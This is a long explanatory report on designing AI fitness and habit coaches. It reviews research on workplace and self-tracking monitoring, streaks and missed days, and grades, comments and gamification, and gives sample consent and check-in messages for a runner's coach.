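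Satisfaction was lower and stress higher in studies where the monitoring system gave feedback. Feedback at work may remind people that their boss has the same numbers. Since these are comparisons between different studies, the ones with feedback might also just have covered more stressful jobs. An AI coach that shows its figures only to the user avoids the first problem, but a designer still shouldn't assume that more feedback is always better.

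Ravid and colleagues looked at much of the same research and found a small positive link between monitoring and task performance (0.11). They agree about stress (0.19) and found a stronger link with feeling that one's privacy had been invaded (0.34). Only three samples measured autonomy, and their average of −0.12 could easily be due to chance. This literature therefore provides surprisingly little evidence about the experience most central to self-determination theory.

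Ravid and colleagues also compared the purposes of monitoring. Employees' attitudes were worse when monitoring was meant to appraise performance or prevent losses (−0.20). They were better when it was meant for development (+0.20), but that figure comes from three samples and is so uncertain that the true relationship could be negative. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress. Ravid and colleagues conclude more confidently that employees have better attitudes when monitoring is transparent and less invasive.

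Two later surveys count against the idea that the effect of monitoring depends on its purpose. Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, questioned more than 360 blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany. They counted how many of 15 kinds of monitoring each worker reported, such as recording how fast they worked. Workers who reported more monitoring also reported more stress. This link was no weaker among those who saw the monitoring as supportive, and no stronger among those who saw it as controlling. Having a supervisor who involved staff in decisions, or an influential works council (an elected body that represents employees), made no detectable difference to the link either.

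The other survey, *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), followed 223 employees in China over two time points. Both developmental monitoring and monitoring meant to prevent misconduct were associated with better performance, partly because employees who reported more of either also felt more capable. A simple version of the theory would have predicted a benefit only from developmental monitoring.

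Neither survey assigned people to a type of monitoring, and differences of this sort are hard to detect with a few hundred people. But the German workers described the purpose as they saw it, so the result can't be explained by workers disbelieving what management told them. The experiments by Enzle and Anderson and by Schlund and Zitek are still the better test of whether purpose can matter. The surveys are a reason to doubt that it matters much once monitoring is part of daily work, and a reason to reduce monitoring as well as explain it.

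*The algorithmic management paradox* (Lu, 2026) reviews 41 sources on software that assigns, monitors and evaluates work. Lu distinguishes between freedom over when to work, how to do it, and what to decide, because software often increases one while reducing another. A delivery rider may log in whenever he likes but have no say in which jobs he gets. Similarly, an exercise app may let a runner pick the day but mark the session incomplete if she leaves out the stretches. Lu proposes, for researchers to test, that such systems are most likely to support lasting performance when workers keep real control over methods and decisions, and when they can get an explanation, contest a result and ask a human to review it. In an exercise app, being able to contest a result would let users correct the record when a bike ride isn't counted.

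### Tracking for oneself

When nobody else receives the data, most of the reasons to feel controlled disappear. People may still come to depend on the tracker, and counting may make the activity less enjoyable.

Attig and Franke (2018) studied dependence on activity trackers in *I track, therefore I walk* by asking 210 users about situations when they didn't have their tracker. Some users said they would be less motivated to be active without it. This expected loss of motivation was greater among people who exercised or tracked for external reasons, who disliked uncertainty, or who had little hope of success. It was smaller among people who enjoyed being active.

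That pattern fits self-determination theory, but the survey can't show that trackers reduced anyone's motivation. People were responding to scenarios, and nobody had measured their motivation before they owned a tracker. A runner who skips Saturday's run because her watch is charging may still run more often than she did a year ago. It is also unclear whether people would still feel this way after a month without the device or would get used to its absence within a week.

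*Does your health really benefit from using a self-tracking device?* (Stiglbauer, Weber and Batinic, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which 39 students in Austria received a fitness wristband for two weeks while 41 others waited for theirs. The wristband counted steps and measured heart rate, and students could also install an app that tracked their sleep. The researchers did not ask for the data, because they thought privacy worries might put people off. This was therefore close to pure self-tracking, although the students took part for course credit.

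Students with a wristband reported slightly larger improvements in physical health and sense of accomplishment than students who were waiting. The difference in overall well-being was not significant. Everyone, including the waiting group, became more health-conscious, perhaps because the questionnaires made them think about their health. The benefits were larger among the 21 students who used the app, but they had chosen to use it and may have been keener from the start.

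The sense of accomplishment is roughly what the theory would call competence, and nothing in the trial suggests that two weeks of tracking did harm. But all the results are self-reports, and the researchers did not measure the students' activity after they returned the wristbands. The trial also covered only the first two weeks, when a new gadget is most enjoyable. Stiglbauer and colleagues cite an industry survey in which a third of users had abandoned their tracker within three months.

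They also doubt that undermining applies to health behaviour at all, since people usually exercise for the result, as with the knee exercises. That is less reassuring for someone who walks because she likes walking. *Wellbeing in the Making* (Karapanos, Gouveia and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Etkin (2016) in which people who counted their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less.

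Karapanos and colleagues collected more favourable accounts from 133 tracker users. Some said they felt more in control of their exercise, and others felt closer to relatives who had bought them a tracker or joined in. However, the researchers had asked for an outstanding positive experience, so the accounts don't show how common such experiences are. Users also lost interest in the numbers. On a five-point scale, their ratings of how often they checked their data fell from 3.8 in the first weeks to 2.7 later. One user concluded that "numbers are just numbers" because the tracker had never shown that coffee was spoiling their sleep.

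That complaint is a good argument for letting an AI coach read the data, since a coach might notice the coffee. For a user who enjoys running, the coach could also suggest leaving the watch at home once a week. If she finds she doesn't want to run without it, she has learned something about why she runs, and she can decide whether it bothers her.

### Asking for data one item at a time

A coach should ask for data only if it can say what it would do differently with it. Location might help it suggest a flatter route, but a coach that never suggests routes doesn't need to know where the user is. Collecting less data also gives the coach fewer chances to make an "inane" or unfair comment.

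Our runner has already agreed to a check-in on Sundays. When she connects her watch, the coach could propose a separate agreement:

> Your watch can send me your runs and your resting heart rate. I'd use the runs to fill in Sunday's check-in, and the heart rate to suggest an easier day when you seem tired. I don't need your location or sleep data, so I won't collect either unless you turn it on. If I get something wrong, you can correct me and I'll use your version. The company that runs me stores this data, and its staff can open it only if you report a problem. I won't send it to your friends, employer or insurer. If you want to share something, you'll see exactly what the other person would get before it's sent. You can switch off any of this and keep your plan. In six weeks I'll ask whether it's still useful.

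The sentence about staff is an example, and a company would have to replace it with whatever is true. If an outside firm supplies the language model and receives the conversations, the company should disclose that in the agreement.

When the data serve only the runner's own plan, a coach can accept her account over the watch's data without inviting cheating, because she gains nothing by lying. A coach that argues with her about a bike ride has started to act like an inspector. Once money depends on the number, somebody has to check it, which is a good reason to keep money out of a tool meant to help her think.

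### Who should receive the data?

The table applies these findings to the people and companies most likely to receive a user's data. Some direct evidence supports the rows for self-tracking, the AI coach and the employer, but the advice about friends and insurers is based mainly on the theory.

| Who receives the data | How she will probably take it | What makes it feel more like control | What makes it feel more like help |
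|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user | Help, unless she uses the numbers to judge herself | A target she didn't choose; a count she can't hide | She picks what to count, can hide it, and sometimes goes without |
| AI coach | Help if it uses the data to improve her plan; control if it mainly passes verdicts | Criticism based on missing or wrong data; sensors she didn't know were on | It explains why it wants each item, accepts corrections and offers suggestions she can decline |
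| Friend | Depends on the friendship and on who suggested sharing | Automatic reports of every failure; a friend who decides whether she pays a fine | She sends the update herself, they both share, and either can stop without explaining |
| Employer | Control, because the employer can affect her pay and her job | Individual figures, targets and bonuses; a "voluntary" scheme that managers expect people to join | The employer pays for the tool but sees no individual data, and nobody loses anything by declining |
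| Insurer | Control if her premium depends on the number | A device that recognises only some activities; no way to correct a mistake | The insurer offers the tool without receiving the data; if it must have data, she can qualify in several ways and appeal to a person |

An employer that pays for a walking program can ask for group totals to check whether its money is well spent. These totals protect individuals' privacy only if the group is large, because in a team of four everyone can work out who didn't walk.

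The recipient of the data can also change after the user has agreed to share it. Suppose the runner's employer starts paying for her coach and, a year later, asks the supplier for each employee's weekly runs so it can reward the most active. She told the coach about her bad weeks on the understanding that only she would benefit. The supplier should explain to every user what the employer wants and why, ask for consent again, and treat silence as a refusal. The new agreement should cover only future runs, because she might have recorded the past year differently if she had known her manager would read it.

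## Deciding whether to use streaks and how to handle a missed day

Streaks get people to come back, at least for a few weeks. The best experiments don't show whether people become more or less interested in the activity itself. Even a very reliable person will soon lose a daily streak through ordinary bad luck. For most AI coaches, a forgiving weekly count that users can turn off is better than a daily streak. For activities that people already enjoy, having no streak is often better.

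### How a count becomes a goal

A runner who starts a streak to get fitter can end up running to keep the streak. In *On or Off Track*, Silverman and Barasch (2022) argue that people come to treat an unbroken record as a meaningful goal, separate from their reason for the activity. Their interest began with a man who suddenly stopped making an effort at something he had been tracking. He said it no longer seemed so important because he had forgotten to track it the week before, according to the University of Delaware.

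A streak probably motivates people differently as it gets longer. The language-learning app Duolingo points out that going from two days to three makes a streak 50 per cent longer, while going from 200 to 201 adds only half a per cent. A beginner enjoys watching the number grow. Someone on day 200 gains little from another day but loses a lot by missing one, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain (loss aversion).

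Silverman and Barasch ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 people. Their summary of the research, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* (INSEAD Knowledge), describes one in which participants did three strength exercises and logged them in an app. Everybody then did a fourth, but some learned from the app that it hadn't been logged. Participants then chose between another strength exercise and a different type of exercise. Of those with an intact streak in the log, 66.2 per cent chose strength again, compared with 57.9 per cent of those with a broken one.

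Both groups had done the same four exercises and knew it, so the difference came from the record alone. The effect was small, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2. The people with a broken streak didn't give up exercise, since the alternative was to exercise in another way.

That comparison can't show whether the intact streak encouraged people or the broken one discouraged them. Another experiment, in which people answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian, suggests that both happen. People with an intact Portuguese streak were more likely to continue with Portuguese if the app highlighted the streak than if it didn't, and people with a broken streak were less likely to continue if the app highlighted the break. So an app that displays "You lost your 12-day streak" may do worse than one that doesn't mention the loss.

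A broken streak had a larger effect when people blamed themselves than when they could blame something else, such as a fault in the app, and a smaller effect when they had a chance to repair it. Almost half of the participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or restore a streak. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are a "win-win" because users do what they set out to do and "that engagement means money for the business". That is true as long as the user still wants to do the activity the streak counts.

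Streaks can work better than higher pay. OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of a journal on organisational behaviour, reports six studies in which people completed more work when their pay rose with each consecutive task than when they earned a larger but constant amount. The researchers think the rising payments committed people to earning as much as possible.

### Streak messages for 60,000 pupils

Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2026), in *Streaks to Success?*, tested streaks on a much larger scale. They worked with 60,000 Peruvian pupils in grades four to six whose households had used a maths app called Conecta Ideas during the school year. Over six weeks of the summer holiday in 2022, the app offered 30 exercises a week, which no teacher required. The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to four groups:

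- 24,000 pupils received no messages during the six weeks.
- 12,000 received a generic reminder every Monday that new exercises were available.
- 12,000 received the Monday reminder and a personalised one on Thursday, which used the child's name and either congratulated her on taking part that week or encouraged her to do so.
- 12,000 received the Monday reminder and a Thursday message about their streak, for example that they could reach three weeks in a row that day.

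The table adds the estimated effect of each message to the average for pupils who got none.

| Percentage | No messages | Generic reminder | Personalised reminder | Streak message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who used the app at least once | 5.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Weeks of use, among pupils who used it at all | 32 | 34 | 39 | 41 |
| Weeks of use, among all pupils | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Exercises attempted, among all pupils | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

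Streak messages roughly doubled use, but so did personalised reminders that didn't mention a streak. Personalised reminders got more children to start, but children who received streak messages used the app in more of the weeks once they had started, and more of them kept going for all six weeks (about 0.8 per cent, against 0.6 per cent with personalised reminders). The comparison of weeks used among children who started is less reliable, because the two types of message may have attracted different children. If personalised reminders brought in more half-interested children, that alone would lower the average number of weeks used in that group.

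Much of the extra use came on Mondays and Thursdays, when the messages went out. So a designer could get most of the benefit without a streak by sending friendly, well-timed reminders.

The researchers also found no sign that streak messages discouraged children who had missed a week. Gaps of two to five weeks were no more common with streak messages than with personalised reminders. However, over 90 per cent of the pupils never opened the app, so this measure mostly reflects children who never had a streak.

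The wording may also have protected them. A child who had missed the previous week read that she could start collecting weeks today, or that it was great to have her back. The messages never said that she had lost anything. The streaks also counted weeks, so a child could skip six days out of seven without breaking her streak. The result is encouraging for this gentle design, but it doesn't show that losing a 200-day streak is harmless.

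About 1,500 pupils took a maths test in the week after the messages ended. Those who had received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had received none, but the difference between streak messages and the other reminders was not statistically significant. Streak messages had also made pupils more likely to take the test, so the groups of test-takers may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

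### What happens when nobody counts

Neither set of experiments measured intrinsic motivation. Silverman and Barasch studied what people chose while they could see the log. People with an intact streak felt a greater sense of accomplishment, but someone can be proud of a streak without finding the activity interesting. In Peru, the pupils who had received streak messages were the most likely to take the test, which is a good sign, but the app had sent everyone two reminders that week. To measure free choice, researchers would need to remove the count and the messages and then see how much people do.

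*The ABC of digital health* (2026) warns that streaks and points can displace the intrinsic motivation that sustains a behaviour, and cites the 1999 meta-analysis of reward experiments. The worry is reasonable, but those experiments tested rewards such as money and prizes. A streak is partly a reward and partly a record of what someone has done, so the results may not apply to streaks.

The closest thing to a test of streaks comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. In May 2016, without warning, it removed the counters on users' profiles that showed their current and longest streaks of days with a contribution. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

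After the streak counter disappeared, long streaks became less common. Developers contributed less at weekends and had fewer days with exactly one contribution. Moldon and colleagues suspect that developers had made many of those single contributions only to keep their streaks going. Some developers who had publicly set out to contribute for 100 days in a row gave up, even though a calendar on their profile still showed their activity. Those with streaks of more than 200 days didn't react immediately, perhaps because their routine no longer depended on the counter.

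This shows that the counter had been motivating some of the work, but not that it had damaged anyone's interest in programming. Testing for damage would require knowing how much the same people worked before they ever saw a counter. They may have worked less at weekends just because they were resting. The counters were also public, and employers look at these profiles, so some developers may have kept a streak to impress other people. A private streak might have less influence.

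The single contributions are a warning for an AI coach. When Folk suggests writing 150 words to save a streak, a writer who gets going may well write 500. But if she types 150 bad words every night for a month, the streak is measuring her commitment to keeping it going.

### Duolingo and Khan Academy

Duolingo has published several results in favour of streaks, but most come from comparing one version of the streak with another. In one such test, a new animation for extending a streak made beginners 1.7 per cent more likely to be using the app a week later. In another, letting people hold two "streak freezes", each of which covers a missed day, raised the number of daily learners by 0.38 per cent. Aulagnon and colleagues mention a more direct figure from the company, a 1 per cent increase in daily users when it highlighted streaks, but Duolingo hasn't described that test in detail.

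Duolingo also reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course. This is little evidence that streaks help, because keen learners are more likely to do both.

Singman, in *The Psychology of Hot Streak Game Design*, describes a more useful change. Duolingo used to require people to meet their daily goal to keep their streak, so those who set ambitious goals often lost it. Almost 40 per cent of learners who had been active two days in a row had no streak. The company then let a single lesson extend the streak, whatever the learner's goal, and the number of people with streaks of at least seven days rose by more than 40 per cent. Some of that increase was automatic, since an easier rule produces longer streaks even if nobody changes what they do. But learners with ambitious goals no longer lost their streaks on days when they completed a lesson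 but fell short of their goal.

In *Streaks are going away on January 4, 2021*, the free online school Khan Academy gave three reasons for retiring its daily streak. More than 99 per cent of learners didn't use it regularly, the old feature was hard to maintain, and some learners and teachers had found it demotivating, especially when illness or a lack of Wi-Fi broke a streak. Khan Academy considerately gave badges to people who still had long streaks.

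Khan Academy later changed its mind and introduced a new streak that counts weeks, according to its *Introducing Streaks and Levels!* A learner extends the streak by reaching proficiency in at least one skill, not just by opening the site or watching a video. This solves two problems with the old version, because a day without Wi-Fi doesn't break the streak and the count reflects something learned.

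Six months after the relaunch, Khan Academy's *Keeping your streak alive* reported that half a million students had maintained their streaks in a single week, and presented this as proof that daily study habits were spreading. But the streaks are weekly, so they can't show that anyone studies daily, and there is no comparison group to show whether streaks made students do more.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Both found that strict daily rules drove some people away, and both relaxed those rules. Their evidence is mostly about who keeps using the product, which isn't the same as who learns.

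### What a missed day costs

Missing one day does very little harm to a habit. In *How Are Habits Formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day in the same situation, such as going for a run before dinner. For 12 weeks, the volunteers reported how automatic it felt. Among those whose reports fitted the expected curve, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become nearly as automatic as it would get, and the range was 18 to 254 days. Missing a single opportunity made no material difference to how the habit formed.

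A daily streak resets to zero after one missed day. One participant in *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement* (2025), a study of digital mental health tools, described their reaction to forgetting once or twice: "I might as well just like give up the whole thing." This is a single comment, but it shows how a counter can turn a trivial lapse into a serious one.

Most people will also lose a daily streak fairly soon. Suppose someone manages her habit on 95 per cent of days, and each day is independent of the others. Her chance of completing 28 days in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 28 times:

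0.95²⁸ ≈ 0.24

Out of 100 people this reliable, about 24 would do the habit on all 28 days and the other 76 would see their count go back to zero, even though the 100 people would average more than 26 days each.

Now suppose that the goal is at least five days in each week. She succeeds if she misses no days, one day or two days:

0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.996

The 7 and the 21 are the numbers of ways to miss one day and two days out of seven. Her chance of doing this four weeks in a row is 0.996⁴, or about 98.5 per cent. The table gives results for other levels of reliability, and for a 28-day streak with two freezes.

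| Chance of managing any one day | 28 days in a row | 28 days with two freezes | Five days in seven, four weeks running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 75% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 95% | 24% | 84% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 46% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 6% | 53% |

In practice, missed days tend to cluster. Someone with flu, for example, misses three or four in a row. This makes perfect months somewhat more common than the table suggests and the weekly goal somewhat harder to keep, but the general pattern still holds. A daily streak mostly separates extremely reliable people from very reliable ones, and the people who most need a coach are less reliable than both.

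A looser goal has a drawback too, since someone who is allowed two days off may take them every week. In *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves* (2017), Marissa Sharif and Suzanne Shu tested an alternative by giving some people a demanding goal with a small reserve of days off for emergencies. These people persisted more than those with an easier goal or those with the same goal and no reserve. The reserve kept a slip from ending the attempt, and people were reluctant to use it on an ordinary day. Duolingo cites research on this kind of slack to explain its streak freezes.

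### Choosing a more forgiving streak

Designers can combine several ways to soften a streak, but some have better evidence than others. For example, none of the studies above compared a running total with a streak, so the case for totals rests on common sense.

| Option | Why it may help | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Count weeks | One bad day rarely breaks the streak | A user may leave everything until Sunday |
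| Freezes | A missed day uses up a spare, and the count survives | Selling them gives the company a reason to make users anxious |
| Repair | In Silverman and Barasch's experiments, it softened the effect of a break | Making up a missed run can mean training too hard |
| Running total | It never goes down, so "40 runs since March" stays true after a bad week | It gives little reason to act today |
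| Quiet reset | The coach doesn't draw attention to the loss | The user may feel misled if the coach hides the rule |
| Off switch | Someone who dislikes the count can keep the rest of the coach | Users may not find it, or may not want to "waste" a long streak |

Several products already use streaks that allow for missed days. The company Simply, which makes a piano app, counts weeks with at least one practice session and gives each user two freezes, which the app uses automatically. Users earn another freeze for every five weeks in a row. MobyMax, a learning program for schools, counts only school days, so pupils don't lose their streaks over weekends.

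Silverman and Barasch also suggest that companies accept part of the responsibility for a broken streak, so that users blame themselves less. A coach should do this only when it's true, for example after an outage. Accepting blame when a runner skipped a run to watch television would be comforting but manipulative.

For our runner, a daily streak would be a mistake because her plan includes two rest days and a sore shin might need more. A streak of five-run weeks would also be hard to keep. Even if her chance of doing each planned run rose to 80 per cent, she would have only about a 1 per cent chance of four perfect weeks in a row. If three runs a week were enough to extend the streak, her chance of keeping it for four weeks would be about 79 per cent. The plan could still aim for five runs, as Duolingo separated the streak from the daily goal.

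The coach should settle the rules with her before she has anything to lose. They might agree that a week with three runs counts, that weeks of illness or injury neither extend nor break the streak, and that she can use one spare week every two months without giving a reason. *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement* includes a similar idea, in which users mark difficult days and the tool then expects less of them. If she catches a cold after two runs, the coach could write:

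> You ran twice this week before you caught a cold. Your count stays at six weeks because we agreed to leave out weeks when you're ill. Do you want an easier plan for next week, or a few more days off first?

If she wasn't ill and has no spare week left, the count goes back to zero, but the coach doesn't need to announce it:

> Two runs this week, which makes 22 since we started. Next week's plan is ready. Would you like to change anything?

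The message doesn't draw attention to the lost streak, but she can still see the streak on her progress page. If she asks about it, the coach should tell her plainly that it has restarted.

Even this gentle streak makes the most sense for users who want a count and are working on something they value but find dull, such as vocabulary, that benefits from regular practice. If someone else imposed the goal, a streak adds another way to fail.

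The coach should also offer to end a streak once the user no longer needs it. *How to check in continually over 4,000 days* (2026), an account of nearly eleven years of daily check-ins on a learning platform, describes a feeling of disgust that can appear long after checking in has become routine, and recommends a break of up to two weeks when it does. This is one person's experience, and the same account recommends repairing missed days to protect the record. Still, if someone this committed needs a break from the streak, ordinary users probably do too.

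### The off switch in EU proposals

European law may soon require that users be able to turn off some streaks. In September and November 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, on protecting children online, and the Digital Fairness Act, on consumer protection. Fernandes and Palumbo note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

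According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would require services to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be expected to. That test depends on what a feature does, so it could cover a daily streak with a countdown and a warning at eleven at night. A weekly count with spare weeks seems a less likely target, though regulators and courts would have to decide. The KIDS Act would also require child-friendly design in AI chatbots, social networks and games, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*.

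Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the Digital Fairness Act also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". The law would therefore treat deciding to stay on an app much like deciding to buy something. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover and a start date 12 months after the law enters into force. Both acts are still proposals, and Parliament and the member states could change them.

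Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. Her criticism applies well to streaks, because someone who feels unable to break a 300-day streak is unlikely to look for the setting that removes it. A coach could offer the choice by asking once a month, "Is the count still helping, or shall I hide it for a while?" Hiding the count should not change the user's plan, history or Sunday check-in.

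## Reporting progress through grades, points, rankings and comments

Besides a streak, most coaching tools show some kind of score. A score shows the user how she is doing, but it can also give her a new reason to act: getting a better score. In schools, grades based on class rank have lowered pupils' interest compared with written comments, but points and badges have slightly raised students' motivation on average.

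### Four formats

Our runner planned five runs this week and did three. An app could report that in four formats:

- A raw record lists what she did: runs on Monday, Saturday and Sunday.
- A comparison with her own plan adds what she meant to do: three runs out of five.
- A grade or verdict judges the result: "C-", or "poor week".
- A ranking compares her with other people: fourteenth out of twenty runners.

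Points can report progress in different ways, depending on how a tool uses them. If a user earns ten points for each run, the total just records the number of runs in different units, but a leaderboard uses the same points to rank users.

Each format depends on a different assumption. The record assumes only that the watch works. "Three out of five" assumes that five was a sensible plan, "C-" assumes that somebody has decided what a good week is, and "fourteenth" assumes that the other nineteen people are worth comparing her with.

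The formats also give her different reasons for a fourth run. If she runs to get closer to five, she is following a plan she made. If she runs to get a B, she is trying to improve how the app rates her. If she runs to overtake someone, how much she needs to run depends on what a stranger does.

### Grades and comments in twelve classrooms

People who argue against grades often cite Butler's *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988). She randomly assigned 12 school classes in Israel, with pupils about 12 years old, to three kinds of feedback, four classes to each. Her analysis covers 132 pupils from the top and bottom quarters of their classes.

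1. Everyone did two tasks that children of this age enjoy, making words from a set of letters and thinking of uses for an object. Nobody expected feedback.
2. Two days later the pupils got their work back with a comment, a grade or both. They then did new tasks and expected the same kind of feedback again.
3. Three hours later they got that work back too, and did a last set of tasks. This time the experimenters told them that nobody would evaluate the work.

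Each comment was one sentence about something the pupil had done fairly well and something to try, such as finding more long words. The grades ran from 40 to 99 and showed how each pupil had done compared with the rest of the class. After each session the pupils rated their interest out of seven.

| Feedback and school achievement | Before any feedback | Expecting more feedback | Expecting no more |
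|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, high achievers | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.61 |
| Comments, low achievers | 6.05 | 6.23 | 6.45 |
| Grades, high achievers | 6.35 | 5.62 | 4.47 |
| Grades, low achievers | 6.27 | 3.52 | 4.39 |
| Both, high achievers | 6.42 | 5.71 | 4.95 |
| Both, low achievers | 6.27 | 4.03 | 4.85 |

Pupils who got only comments stayed interested. Low achievers who got grades lost interest at once, while high achievers kept most of theirs as long as they expected another grade and lost it once they expected no more. Butler also asked pupils how many extra tasks they would like, from one to seven. The average was about 6 after comments alone, 4 after comments with grades, and 3.4 after grades alone.

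Adding a comment to a grade helped very little. Nearly all the pupils who got only a comment could remember at least part of it, but only 45 per cent of those who also got a grade could. When the comment suggested using more short words, 87 per cent of the comment-only group wrote more of them in the last session, compared with 31 per cent of those who also got a grade. If an app shows a grade above a comment, people may read only the grade.

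### How far Butler's results reach

The grades in this experiment were really rankings. *Grades Versus Comments* (Guskey, 2019) points out that Butler didn't test grades for meeting a known standard, which might have worked differently. Nor did she test unkind comments, such as telling a child that her paper was one of the worst in the class. Guskey's claim that grades harmed only the low achievers is true only of the session in which pupils expected another grade. By the end, the high achievers had lost nearly two points out of seven.

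The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the last session, the comments and grades groups differed by about two standard deviations, roughly five times the typical effect in the reward experiments. A single sentence of feedback is unlikely to make that much difference everywhere. The experiment also lasted only three days. Butler assigned whole classes to each type of feedback but analysed the pupils individually, so one unusually bored class could have influenced the result more than her statistics allow for.

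Butler doubted that cognitive evaluation theory could explain her results. If grades lower interest because they feel controlling, she argued, interest should have dropped as soon as pupils received them, and pupils with bad grades should have ended up less interested than pupils with good ones. She thought that comments kept the children's attention on the task, whereas grades moved it to how clever they looked, so even the able children had little reason to try once nobody was going to compare them. Butler had made a similar argument in an earlier paper, and Ryan and Deci (1989) replied in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation* that she had misrepresented their theory.

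In *Autonomy and Task Performance*, Pulfrey, Darnon and Butera (2013) gave some students ordinary grades, some generous grades and some no grade. Those without grades were more interested in the task and more willing to continue with it, and their stronger sense of autonomy accounted for both differences.

Both theories give designers a reason not to grade people by rank, so designers don't have to settle this dispute. Butler's explanation also suggests that someone who gets an A every week may seem very happy with the app and still lose interest when the grades stop.

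### When the alternative is silence

Every group in Butler's 1988 experiment got feedback, so the experiment can't show whether a grade is better than no feedback. Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation*, combined studies from primary and secondary schools that compared grades with no feedback and with comments. Pupils who got grades achieved more than pupils who got no feedback, but were less motivated. They achieved less and were less motivated than pupils who got comments.

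Compared with no feedback, grades may get people to do more work but lower their motivation, while comments avoid this trade-off. These are average effects, and they varied with the kind of motivation, the type of comment and how well the pupils were doing at school.

Grades and comments together may also do better than Butler's results suggest. Ohio State University describes a study by Koenka in which students who received a grade with written comments on a high-stakes test gained more motivation than students who received no feedback. Students who have just taken an important test are eager to know how they did, so getting no feedback may be worse for them than for children doing word puzzles.

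A low grade is probably a problem for more reasons than being bad news. *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation* (Fong, Patall and colleagues, 2018) combined 78 studies and found that negative feedback had no effect on intrinsic motivation compared with neutral feedback or none. An earlier version of the analysis, the thesis *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, found that people were less motivated and felt less capable after negative feedback than after positive feedback. Telling the runner that she missed two runs is therefore unlikely to do much more harm than saying nothing, though she would prefer positive feedback.

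### What points and badges do on average

Gamification means adding game elements, such as points, badges, levels and leaderboards, to an activity that isn't a game. Three recent meta-analyses found that students in gamified classes were more motivated than students in ordinary ones, which suggests that scores don't generally undermine motivation. Li, Hew and Du (2024), in *Gamification enhances student intrinsic motivation, perceptions of autonomy and relatedness*, looked only at intrinsic motivation. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* (2025) covered schoolchildren and included extrinsic motivation. Ratinho, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Gamification on Mathematics Engagement and Motivation in Secondary School and Higher Education*, combined several kinds of motivation, including students' confidence in their own ability.

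| Students | Studies or comparisons | Effect (*g*) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School and university, intrinsic motivation only | 35 comparisons, 2,500 people | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| School, all motivation | 31 studies | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.87 |
| Secondary school and university, mathematics | 11 studies | 0.38 | 0.11 to 0.66 |

The reviews' different definitions of motivation explain little of the gap between the top two rows, because the effect on schoolchildren's intrinsic motivation alone was 0.64. Age may explain more, since the effect was 1.02 in secondary schools and 0.31 in primary schools, and most of the studies Li and colleagues reviewed took place in universities.

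The estimated effect also depends on the quality of the studies. When Ratinho and colleagues left out the weaker ones, their estimate fell to 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.58. Li and colleagues found an effect of 0.61 where the same teacher taught the gamified and ordinary classes, and −0.14 where different teachers did, since differences between teachers can easily outweigh the effect of a badge.

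In all three reviews, results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Although the averages are good evidence against a general claim that points and badges harm motivation, they don't reliably predict how a particular app will affect it.

They also don't contradict the reward experiments as directly as they seem to. Those experiments found the clearest harm in what people did after the reward ended. Nearly all the studies Li and colleagues reviewed used questionnaires, and none used a free-choice measure. Students may truthfully report that a class with badges is more fun without choosing to do any extra algebra at home.

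### Novelty and bundled features

Li and colleagues found that gamification had one of its weakest effects on feelings of competence (0.28, barely significant), even though points are supposed to work by making people feel competent. The effects on autonomy (0.64) and relatedness (1.78) were larger, but the figure for relatedness comes from only four studies. Leaderboards probably didn't cause such a large increase in relatedness. Gamified courses often add teamwork, stories and a choice of assignments along with the points, and any of these could have produced the benefit.

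In *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found 16 studies of gamified courses that also gave out real rewards, such as small gifts or extra marks. Only two compared the same gamified course with and without the reward, so most of the others can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the gamification.

The effect may also wear off. In Li and colleagues' review, it was largest in courses that lasted one to three months (0.61) and close to zero, or slightly negative, in those longer than a semester. The courses and students differed, so something other than time could explain the pattern. But people who build habit apps hope users will stay longer than a semester, and a six-week trial of a new points system would probably overstate its long-term benefit.

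The evidence about competition is mixed. In seven of the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, students near the bottom of a public leaderboard reported discomfort. But Ratinho and colleagues found that competitive designs did no worse on average than others, and Bai and colleagues found better academic performance where students could win small rewards for outdoing their classmates. Some people enjoy competing, so an average can hide how competition affects those who come last.

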